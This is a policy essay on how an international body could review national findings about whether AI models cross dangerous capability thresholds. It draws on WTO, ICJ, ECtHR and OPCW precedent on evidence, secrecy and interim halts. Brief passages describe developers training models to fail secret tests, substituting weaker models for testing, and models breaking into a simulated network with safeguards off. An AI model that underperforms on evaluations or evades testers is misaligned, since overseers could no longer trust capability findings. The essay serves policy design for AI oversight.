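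The finding also needs a consequence, because if developers could carry on as before, a home institute could run a few tests, announce that it cannot rule out a crossing and stop there. If the finding brought temporary restrictions, the developer would want the institute to gather better evidence quickly. The reviewing body would also need to stop rival states from exploiting the fact that no test can prove a model will never do something. Those states should have to point to a real gap in the evidence, not just the kind of theoretical doubt that the WTO's judges dismissed in the first hormones case.

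### The response

Skill in testing does not give an institute special authority to decide what should follow from a finding. If the agreement requires a halt, a reviewer need only check whether the state imposed it. The state could still choose how to do this, for example through a licence condition, a court order or inspections, and the reviewer could ask whether a reasonable government would expect the chosen method to stop the work.

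The Astra release illustrates how, without a prescribed response, the same finding could lead to different decisions. OpenAI treated the Critical finding as a reason for stronger safeguards, but another government or company might have treated it as a reason not to release the model at all. If an agreement left this choice to the home state, the other parties would have a say in the threshold but not in what happens when a model reaches it.

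### The WTO test applied to a clearance

An invented case shows how the four-step test from *Continued Suspension*, the 2008 hormones ruling, would work on a finding of "not crossed".

The threshold is a 50% success rate on a simulated attack. An institute gives Model N 100 attempts, with the developer's filters on and a limit of 20 million tokens per attempt. The model succeeds 30 times. In 22 of the 70 failures, a filter blocked the model, and in 18 others the model reached the token limit while still making progress. The institute reports that the model did not cross the threshold. It justifies the token limit by citing its own earlier study, in which older models stopped improving before 20 million tokens.

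**Identifying the scientific basis.** The reviewer starts with the institute's evidence, here the hundred runs and the earlier study. This keeps the reviewer from forming its own opinion of Model N and then judging the institute against it. An institute that published only its verdict would fail the review at this step.

**Reviewers should check that the finding rests on respectable science.** The testers are competent and the study was rigorous, so the finding passes. But the WTO's judges accepted minority science so that a cautious government could act on an early warning. If the same rule applied to a finding of "not crossed", an institute could rely on the one respectable laboratory that sees no danger. An AI agreement should therefore require an institute that makes such a finding to address respectable evidence that the threshold has been crossed.

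**The reviewer should check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.** In this case it does not. Results for older models are weak support for the computation budget, because AISI has found that newer models gain more from extra computation. The institute's logs also contain 40 failures with a plausible explanation other than a lack of capability. If half of those attempts had succeeded, Model N would have reached the threshold. The reviewer can reject the finding for these reasons without deciding what the model can do.

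**The reviewer should ask whether the results warrant the measure.** In a WTO food dispute, the measure is a restriction on imports. Model N's home state has restricted nothing, so the reviewer would have to ask whether the results warrant letting the developer continue. The answer depends on how much risk of a mistaken clearance is acceptable. An AI agreement should not leave that choice to the home government, as the WTO would.

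The test also depends on what the institute chose to record. If it had not logged how the failed attempts ended, and the earlier study had covered recent models, the reasoning would have looked sound and the finding might have survived, even though Model N would have been just as capable. The WTO's limit on experts makes this worse, because a panel may not ask them whether they would have done the assessment the same way. The most useful thing an outside tester could tell the reviewer is which settings they would have changed and how much the score might have moved as a result. The reviewer should be free to ask that, and to order a new test of the model if the answer suggests that the finding would change. Without the power to order a new test, the reviewer could only reject the clearance, and nobody would know whether Model N had crossed the threshold.

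A reviewing body that combines these rules could usually review the inference less closely when a national institute reports that a domestic developer's model has crossed a capability threshold.

| Part of the finding | Proposed standard | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Accept the institute's account if the logs and transcripts support it, but require a level of precision fixed in advance | Long tests are expensive, and a model close to the threshold may need hundreds of runs |
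| Inference to an ability | Close review: the institute must answer plausible alternative explanations for a low score, and the reviewer may order new tests | A reviewer can always think of another condition to test, and rivals could use this to delay a clearance |
| Threshold's wording | De novo review, with one reading for all states and freedom over test methods | The reviewing body may decide a technical question late or badly, and its mistake would bind every institute |
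| Response | No latitude over a consequence that the agreement prescribes, and reasonableness review of how the state enforces it | A state can adopt a plausible method and then enforce it weakly |

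## What if the national evidence is secret or the model cannot be retested?

A reviewer can question a time limit or order another test only if the home state shares its evidence or gives access to the model. In June 2026 the United States ordered a classified test of AI cyber capability. In September, according to press reports, it asked two companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers.

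### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

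The order leaves some doubt about how much the director decides. "Such a determination" most naturally refers to the threshold, and a separate clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets the designation. The NSA may well make that decision too, but the order doesn't clearly assign it to the agency.

Developers take part voluntarily. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. Designation therefore does not halt anything, so it is much milder than a finding under the proposed treaties. The order does not require publication of the threshold or any result, and it has no provision for foreign governments. It lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even a classified process can allow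 some disclosure.

The voluntary scheme was ready by its August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Federal agencies have been sued over the scheme (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News.

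### Britain's access to new models

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, without first giving it to the British institute, AISI. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter.

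There is weaker evidence that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models first. It comes from anonymous officials, though from both the American and British governments. Politico reported in September that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an American official told Politico that this order of testing had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately.

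On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described in a speech the government's work with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). He said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access.

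On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run with their safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Testing without safeguards shows that British testers had deep access to a recent American model, but the results do not show that they received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

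This access still depends on another government. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes Narayan as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The United States can also block outside tests by law. Its June export controls on Anthropic covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside of the United States", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

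### What remains to review

Suppose Model M's home state classified the whole test file and announced only that the model had not crossed the threshold. The reviewing body would not know the success count, the four-hour limit or how the failed runs had ended. It would know the agreement's threshold, but could not tell whether the secret tasks measured the ability that threshold describes. The home state might have applied a different threshold, taken from its own classified benchmark. Without access to the model, the reviewing body could not run its own test to find out.

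The standard of review then makes little practical difference. A de novo reviewer would have no evidence to judge, and a reasonableness reviewer would have no reasoning to examine. Both would have to defer completely to the national finding or reject it without having found a fault in it.

Access to either the file or the model would help a great deal, because the reviewer could notice the short time limit in the file or run longer tests on the model. Outsiders can usually test a publicly released model, at least with the developer's filters on, so the hardest cases involve models that are unreleased or available only to selected customers. A halt to training or release would mostly concern these models.

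CEPA, a think tank, writes that other governments do not want to depend on developers' own claims or on classified American assessments.

### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy makes a test more reliable. Scale AI, a company that builds tests with the American institute, has produced 600 questions about chemistry that could have both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the particular questions without gaining the general ability. He wants governments to have tests that no model has seen. His argument is good, though Scale has a commercial interest in it. Under a halt agreement, a developer could also use leaked questions to train a model to fail the test.

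Test details can help attackers too. A benchmark based on unrepaired flaws in real software would show attackers where those flaws are. In the Zero Energy test, the models devised new techniques and built their own tools, so someone could learn to do the same from a full transcript. An intelligence agency's threshold might also reveal what the agency finds difficult.

These are good reasons to protect the tasks, answers and attack methods, but much weaker reasons to hide the number of runs, the time allowed, whether filters were on, or how the failed runs ended. AISI disclosed much of this kind of information about Zero Energy. It reported that a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, and that the simulated network had no human defenders.

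AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router had let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them an easier start than the testers intended. Outside readers can now allow for that. If a classified test had a fault that made the attack harder, it could produce mistaken findings of "not crossed" until its own staff noticed.

### How courts treat withheld evidence

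International courts often face a state that controls the evidence against it. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines, and did not shift the burden of proof. But because that control made direct proof hard to get, the Court let Britain rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence, provided that they left no room for reasonable doubt.

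The Court had such evidence. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and naval experts whom the Court sent to the coast concluded that lookouts there would have seen the minelaying. The Court inferred that Albania must have known about it. Britain also withheld evidence, refusing on grounds of naval secrecy to produce the orders for its ships' passage. The Court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal and judged the passage by what the ships had done.

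An adverse inference treats a government's refusal to provide information as evidence against it. The WTO Appellate Body accepted such inferences in *Canada – Aircraft* (1999), a case Brazil brought over subsidies for Canadian aircraft exports. Canada had refused to give the panel details of how one sale was financed. The Appellate Body held that governments have a duty to answer such requests and that a panel may draw inferences from a refusal. It regarded this as ordinary reasoning from the facts, not as a penalty. But the panel had chosen not to draw the inference, and the Appellate Body let that stand, though it remarked that it might well have decided otherwise. The panel's power to draw inferences therefore did not help Brazil on that sale.

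The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014), about a prisoner whom the CIA had held at a secret site in Poland. The Polish government withheld documents from its criminal investigation, although the court was willing to keep them confidential. The court found that Poland had broken its duty to cooperate and drew inferences from Poland's conduct. It also had flight records, published CIA documents, the reports of earlier inquiries and expert testimony. It concluded beyond reasonable doubt that Poland had known of the CIA's activities.

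In both *Corfu Channel* and *Al Nashiri*, the inference rested partly on evidence from outside the state's control. A reviewer of AI findings might have test results from an earlier version of the model, a second institute's tests, or records of an attack that used the model. Such evidence could cast doubt on a clearance, but it would seldom prove that an unreleased model had crossed a threshold, because a new version can be much more capable than the last, or less capable at one task.

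*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case about Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects, concerned a more limited kind of secrecy. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represented the detainees' interests and could see the secret evidence, but after reading it they needed permission to discuss the case with the detainees. The European Court of Human Rights accepted some secrecy but required the government to disclose enough for a detainee to give the advocate useful instructions.

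Four of the detainees won on this point. The government had told two of them that they had raised money, but had kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism, so they could not answer the key allegation. A developer halted by a classified finding that its model had crossed the threshold would be in a similar position. If the finding was that the model had not crossed it, the states exposed to the model would be unable to respond. They could challenge a statement that testing consisted of "twenty runs of four hours each", but not one that it had been "extensive".

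### Claims of national security

A home state would probably cite national security to defend its secrecy. The main WTO precedent is *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), in which Ukraine challenged Russian limits on goods crossing Russia by road and rail. Article XXI(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its use of this exception.

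The panel disagreed. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency, and found that there was. It let Russia define its own security interests in good faith, and asked only whether the restrictions could plausibly protect them. The panel ruled for Russia, and added that a government must explain its interests more specifically the further the emergency is from armed conflict.

The United States had told the panel that each state alone may judge such a claim, and it has kept to that position. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected its security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States refused to accept the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

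Article XXI(a) is even more relevant to classified tests. It lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, whether or not there is an emergency. If negotiators copied that clause into an AI agreement, the home state could claim a right to withhold the entire test file.

Reviewing a state's secrecy claims for good faith and plausibility would not help much, since it is nearly always plausible that a cyber benchmark contains security secrets. The agreement could instead let the state keep the benchmark secret and let the reviewing body decline to rely on the result, even if the state's reasons for secrecy are genuine. This would avoid a fight over the state's motives, although the United States might object that a right to secrecy is worth little if using it means the developer loses its clearance.

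### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it reveals | What it could detect | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared reviewers | The full test file, to a few people | Hidden results, weak reasoning and unsuitable test limits | A reviewer might leak the benchmark or help a rival |
| Disclosed summary | Run counts, test conditions and results | A test too small or too restricted to support the finding | The details could guide thieves or embarrass the developer |
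| Supervised retest | How the model behaves on the reviewer's own test | False results, and abilities that the home testers missed | Outsiders would be using a sensitive model on protected premises |
| Adverse inference | Nothing | Nothing directly, but it makes withholding evidence costly | The state could lose without anyone showing that its finding was wrong |

**Cleared reviewers** would see the most evidence. They could read the logs, compare the classified tasks with the agreed threshold and tell the reviewing body whether the finding had enough support. Like the special advocates, they might be unable to explain their opinion to anyone without clearance, so the other states would have to trust them. The reviewers would also miss anything the home testers had not recorded or tried.

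The choice of reviewers would be contentious. If the home state granted the clearances, it could exclude anyone likely to be critical. Close allies might be able to agree on reviewers. In October Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). But the United States seems very unlikely to show an NSA benchmark to a Chinese official, or China to show a similar one to an American. A neutral scientist would be easier to accept, but few scientists have the necessary skills and no ties to either country.

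The easiest remedy is to disclose a summary of the evidence. The summary could leave out the tasks but still report the number of attempts and successes, the time and token limits, the state of the filters and how each failed run ended. For Model M, this would be enough to reveal the doubt about the four-hour limit. It would also let other governments with relevant test results respond.

However, a reader cannot tell whether a summary is honest. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that some critics fear political influence could lead officials to alter or mute the American institute's findings. A summary would be more credible if a reviewer with security clearance had checked it against the full file. The reviewer could confirm that the two matched without disclosing any secrets.

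In **a supervised retest**, the reviewer would run its own tasks on the home state's premises and computers. The model would never leave the building, and the reviewer would not need to see the classified benchmark. The results would not depend on the state's own figures, just as an IAEA inspector's measurements do not. Of the four remedies, only this one could reveal an ability the national testers had missed, such as a success that comes after six hours.

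The expense would be modest by government standards. A median GPT-6 Astra solution of Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so twenty runs would cost about $8,600. Run one after another, they would take more than 35 days, longer than the American scheme's 30-day access period, but testers with enough computers could run them in parallel in a few days.

Access to the model is the harder problem because advanced models are attractive to foreign spies. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Reuters could not verify this. Testing on site addresses part of this concern because no copy leaves the country, but a rule like the June export controls would still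 keep out foreign testers. Daily Sabah also reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

The reviewer would also need to guard against deception. The home state could supply a weaker model than the one the developer uses. To detect this, inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the tested model file and later compare it with the file on the developer's servers. If the test ran on the home state's computers, the state could also see the tasks and pass them to the developer, which could train its next model to fail them. The reviewer would therefore need fresh tasks for each visit, or a sealed computer that both sides had inspected beforehand.

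### What a refusal proves

**An adverse inference** needs no access to the evidence or the model, but its strength depends on how often the state withholds results that would have helped it. Suppose a home state withholds the result for every model that has crossed the threshold. The table gives the chance that a model has crossed if its result is withheld, under two starting assumptions.

| Share of results withheld for models below the threshold | If 30% of models have crossed | If 10% of models have crossed |
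|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 10% |
| Half | 46% | 18% |
| A tenth | 81% | 53% |

When a benchmark is secret from the start and a government classifies every result, its refusal to disclose one is not evidence that the result is unfavourable. Drawing that inference would penalise the government for refusing, and the Appellate Body was careful to distinguish such penalties from reasoning about facts. If negotiators want a blanket refusal to count against the home state, they should openly put the burden of proof on that state.

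Offering states safe ways to share the evidence would make a refusal more informative. A state whose model is below the threshold has good reason to refuse if the only alternative is publishing the benchmark. It has less reason to refuse a retest on its own premises using tasks it did not write. If the offer persuaded states with models below the threshold to release 90% of their results instead of half, the chance that a withheld result concealed a crossing would rise from 18% to 53% under the lower starting assumption.

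## What applies while a finding is under review?

Even if the home state hands over every log, a review takes time, and the developer needs to know whether it may release its model in the meantime. An interim rule settles that, and it can matter more than the standard of review. If a very strict reviewer takes two years to reject a clearance, the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

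### The timetable of the Hormones dispute

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 April 1996 | The United States requests a panel on the European ban |
| 20 May 1996 | WTO members establish the panel |
| 18 August 1997 | The panel reports |
| 16 January 1998 | The Appellate Body reports |
| July 1999 | American and Canadian sanctions begin |
| 8 November 2004 | The Europeans open a case against the sanctions |
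| October 2008 | The Appellate Body rules on the second case |

The first case took almost 21 months from the American request to the appeal report, and the whole sequence took twelve and a half years. The Europeans kept a ban in force throughout, although they lost in 1998. In return they faced 100% duties on selected foods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. The European Commission's *WT/DS48* puts the sanctions at US$116.8 million for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada. The sanctions stayed in place while the Europeans challenged them.

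The procedure also rewards delay. A government can block the first request for a panel but not the second, and the United States and Canada each blocked a first request in January 2005 (WTO, 2005).

AI capabilities change much faster than this. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI models complete 80% of the time, as METR measures it, doubles every 4.2 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts it at roughly four. All three appear to rely largely on METR's data, so they are not independent measurements. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated some recent results. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how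 people see its progress.

If task length kept doubling every four months, the best models would complete tasks about 38 times as long after 21 months. Over twelve and a half years the multiple would exceed a hundred billion, so there is good reason not to extend the trend that far. The estimates compare successive models. Model M itself does not become more capable during the review, although testers may find better ways to use it. The trend mostly affects how soon newer models make a ruling on Model M irrelevant.

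### Bodies that act within days

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a much faster procedure for disease outbreaks. Under Article 12 of the International Health Regulations, the Director-General consults the affected state after forming a preliminary view that an outbreak is an international emergency. If the two don't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of experts for its views. The Director-General then makes "the final determination", according to Article 49 as quoted by PAHO (2023), the WHO's regional office for the Americas.

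States amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most states in September 2025. The new text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), keeps the 48-hour period and adds a higher category, the "pandemic emergency". The affected state may present its views to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting. Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

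The 48 hours start only when the Director-General has formed a view, so the deadline does not guarantee an early decision. In January 2020 the committee was divided over the new coronavirus, and the Director-General declared an emergency a week later. WHO recommendations don't bind states, which makes it easier for governments to let one official decide. Even so, the United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, citing its sovereignty. *WHO's Tedros* (Cullinan, 2025) reports the Director-General's reply that the rejection rested on "inaccuracies". An official who could halt the work of an American AI company would surely meet more resistance.

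Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can be sent before anyone has decided whether a suspected violation occurred. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX* sets out how any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. The request must include the information behind the suspicion. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority of all its members. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and the council's deliberations may not delay the inspectors.

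The council has 41 seats, so 31 members must vote to stop an inspection. If the accuser and the accused both hold seats, 39 members can vote, and nine of them can keep the inspection going by not voting to stop it. The accused state may still protect secrets unrelated to the convention.

No state had ever requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have used milder procedures instead. In March 2026, France and other states asked for clarification under another paragraph of Article IX, which gives the accused state ten days to answer, and France sent a further note in May (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026)). A government may hold back from requesting an inspection for fear of exposing its intelligence sources, prompting a request against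 itself, or being embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. A right to challenge in an AI agreement could go unused for the same reasons.

Courts can also order restraint before they decide a case. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand objected to Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. Japan said it needed the extra catch to learn more about the stock. All three countries agreed that the stock was severely depleted, though the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) acknowledged scientific uncertainty about conservation measures. According to ITLOS's *Tribunal Prescribes Provisional Measures*, the tribunal held that the countries should act with "prudence and caution". It ordered them to keep to their last agreed catch limits and to count any experimental catch against those limits, unless the others agreed otherwise.

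The order came on 27 August, a week after the hearings ended. In August 2000 an arbitral tribunal decided it had no jurisdiction over the dispute and revoked the order, which had been in force for almost a year while the science remained unsettled.

The European Court of Human Rights can act in a similar way under Rule 39 of its rules. The current version, in force since March 2024, refers explicitly to "an imminent risk of irreparable harm" (Csúri, *ECtHR Updates Rules of the Court and Issues New Practice Directions*). The court orders interim measures only in exceptional cases, most of which involve a genuine threat to life and limb (European Court of Human Rights, *Applying for interim measures*). In April 2025 it told Serbia not to use sound devices for crowd control after 47 people complained about an incident at a demonstration (Agence Europe, *European Court of Human Rights announces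 interim measure*, 2025). The Serbian government denied having used a sonic weapon. If that was true, the order required little change from it.

A developer loses money during a halt even if its model is harmless. The test of irreparable harm is still useful for AI, because it depends on whether a later ruling could undo the harm. A developer can resume a paused training run from a saved copy, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Lost time may be irreparable too, since no ruling can restore a lead over a competitor.

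### Sixty days with Model M

Suppose the home institute has cleared Model M after it succeeded in 8 of 20 runs, each lasting four hours. On day 0, another state challenges the finding, citing its own tests, in which M succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, each lasting eight hours. The developer plans to release M on day 10, and the reviewing body will rule on day 60.

| | The finding stands | Any challenge triggers a halt | A halt requires a vote |
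|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The developer carries on | The developer must stop | The council calls a vote for day 7 |
| Day 10 | The developer releases M | M stays off the market | The vote has decided whether M is released |
| Day 60, if M has crossed | The public has had M for 50 days | The public has never had M | Depends on the vote |
| Day 60, if M has not crossed | The developer has lost nothing | The developer has lost 50 days of sales | Depends on the vote |

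If the national finding stays in force during review, the standard of review makes no difference before day 60. A de novo reviewer might then halt M, while a reasonableness reviewer might uphold the clearance, but in either case attackers would have had 50 days with the model. Fifty days is a large part of a model's useful life. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and by 1 December AISI had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

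The automatic halt prevents this harm, but it also delays every developer whose model is below the threshold. Fifty days is nearly a quarter of the seven-month American lead over China that Finke assumes. In a vote, governments can consider the evidence, but they will also consider their alliances.

Much of the delay is avoidable. Twenty runs of eight hours each take 160 hours, or less than seven days, even if the testers do them one after another. The rest of the 60 days goes to arranging access, exchanging arguments and reaching a decision. If the agreement settled the terms of access before a dispute arose, the reviewing body could have new results within two weeks, and the choice of interim rule would matter less.

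### Who can abuse each rule

If the national finding stands during the review, the home state gains from delay. It can answer questions slowly, dispute the choice of testers and encourage its developer to release the model early. A deadline for the final ruling would not prevent this, because the reviewing body might reach it without the evidence it needs. A better safeguard would be a halt that begins whenever the home state misses its own deadline for handing over logs or access.

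Rivals could abuse the automatic halt. Six consecutive 60-day challenges would keep a model off the market for almost a year. The agreement could allow only one challenge per finding unless new evidence appeared, but states working together could still take turns by holding back evidence for later challenges. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require them to present all their evidence at the first challenge.

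Under the voting rule, both sides can pressure undecided governments. The home state of a leading developer might offer early access to the developer's models in return for support, or try to postpone the vote. If the vote on Model M slipped from day 7 to day 14, the developer would release the model before the council met. The voting rule therefore needs a short standstill on release from the challenge until the vote.

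Requiring a minimum level of evidence would stop the weakest challenges under any of these rules. The second institute's twelve successes would easily meet that requirement. But if the agreement accepted only test results, nobody could challenge a clearance of an unreleased model that only the home institute had tested. The reviewing body should therefore also accept challenges that identify a specific gap in the published evidence, such as a missing time limit or unexplained failed runs. Somebody has to decide quickly whether a challenge meets the requirement. One option is to use duty judges, as the European court does for Rule 39 requests.

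Compensation is harder to get right. Suppose the halt costs Model M's developer $10 million a day, or $500 million over 50 days, and the challenger must pay if the model turns out to be below the threshold. A government that sees a 40% chance that M has crossed the threshold would expect to pay $300 million, while other countries would share the benefit of stopping a dangerous model, so most governments would keep quiet. A rich rival might willingly pay if the delay was worth more than $500 million to its own developer, so the rule could deter honest challengers but not dishonest ones.

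The Chemical Weapons Convention is more lenient toward accusers. After an inspection, the OPCW's council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one. The council considers whether the accuser should bear any of the costs only if it finds abuse. An AI agreement could compensate developers from a common fund after a mistaken but reasonable challenge, and charge the challenger only for abuse. Members would have to pay into the fund in advance, and a $500 million claim could empty it.

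A short halt reduces that cost. Suppose three duty experts had two days to decide whether the challenge met the minimum level of evidence. If they accepted it, the developer would stop for 14 days while outside testers ran Model M again, and a longer halt would need a vote. If the new runs supported the clearance, the developer could release M on day 16, six days late, at a cost of $60 million. If the runs did not support it, the council would vote with better evidence than it had on day 0. The testers would need prompt access from the home state, so the halt would have to continue for as long as the state refused.

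### How the voting rule decides close cases

Suppose the reviewing body's council has 25 members. The home state and the challenger do not vote. Of the other 23 members, 13 want to halt Model M, eight do not, and two abstain.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A halt needs a majority of votes cast | 11 of 21 | Halt |
| A halt needs two-thirds of votes cast | 14 of 21 | No halt |
| A halt needs a majority of all members | 13 of 25 | Halt, with no vote to spare |
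| A halt proceeds unless three-quarters of all members object | 19 of 25 to prevent it | Halt |

The same opinions about the same evidence can therefore stop the developer or let it carry on, depending on the voting rule. The OPCW's council uses two very different rules. Substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, so 14 of the 41 members can block them, but those 14 could not stop a challenge inspection. In April 2018, after an alleged gas attack at Douma in Syria, diplomats did not expect the council to agree on a response, partly because of the two-thirds rule (TRT World's *US says Russia 'may have tampered' with attack site in Syria*). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection instead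 of launching air strikes.

A tie normally defeats the proposal, so the wording of the proposal matters. If ten members vote to start a halt and ten vote against, the developer carries on, but if a halt is already in force and the vote to lift it is tied, the developer stays stopped. The negotiators would need to decide which outcome a tie should produce, taking into account the harm of wrongly stopping a developer and of wrongly letting it continue.

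A chair's casting vote also breaks ties, but it makes one person's view decisive. In 1966 the International Court of Justice split seven to seven over South Africa's rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. Its president's casting vote defeated the claims by Ethiopia and Liberia, and the result damaged African governments' trust in the court for years. A decision to stop a large country's leading AI developer would be just as hard to defend if it depended on the chair's nationality.

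### Leaving after a defeat

A government that loses such a vote has to restrain one of its most valuable companies because other governments distrust its testers. If a rival's developer keeps working below the threshold, the loss grows every week. The government may also think the majority is wrong or voted for commercial reasons. Leaving the agreement can then look better than complying, particularly if the other members can do little but criticise.

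The notice period limits how quickly a state can leave lawfully. Finke's proposed four months is shorter than the notice required in about 70% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. If a state gave notice on the day of an adverse ruling, it would still have to comply for about four months, long enough for one doubling at the estimated rate. If it gave notice when the challenge began, only about two months would remain after the ruling.

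A notice period can still give diplomats time. North Korea reversed its 1993 decision to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the period ended, though it withdrew again in 2003. Finke points out that many states do not recognise the second withdrawal, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The agreement could bar a state from withdrawing during a dispute. Finke describes a comparable rule in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, under which a state at war stays bound until the conflict ends. An AI agreement could keep a state bound until the review was over and any resulting halt had run for a fixed period. However, a government that expected to lose might refuse to join, and the clause would restrain only a government that was reluctant to break its word.

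Letting the home institute revise its own finding before the council votes may help more. After a retest, the reviewing body could give the institute ten days to do so. Countries under the Kyoto Protocol often preferred to correct their emissions figures themselves, and a government can more easily defend a halt at home if its own scientists watched the new runs and changed their conclusion. If the institute refused, it would have to give the council its explanation of the new results before the vote.
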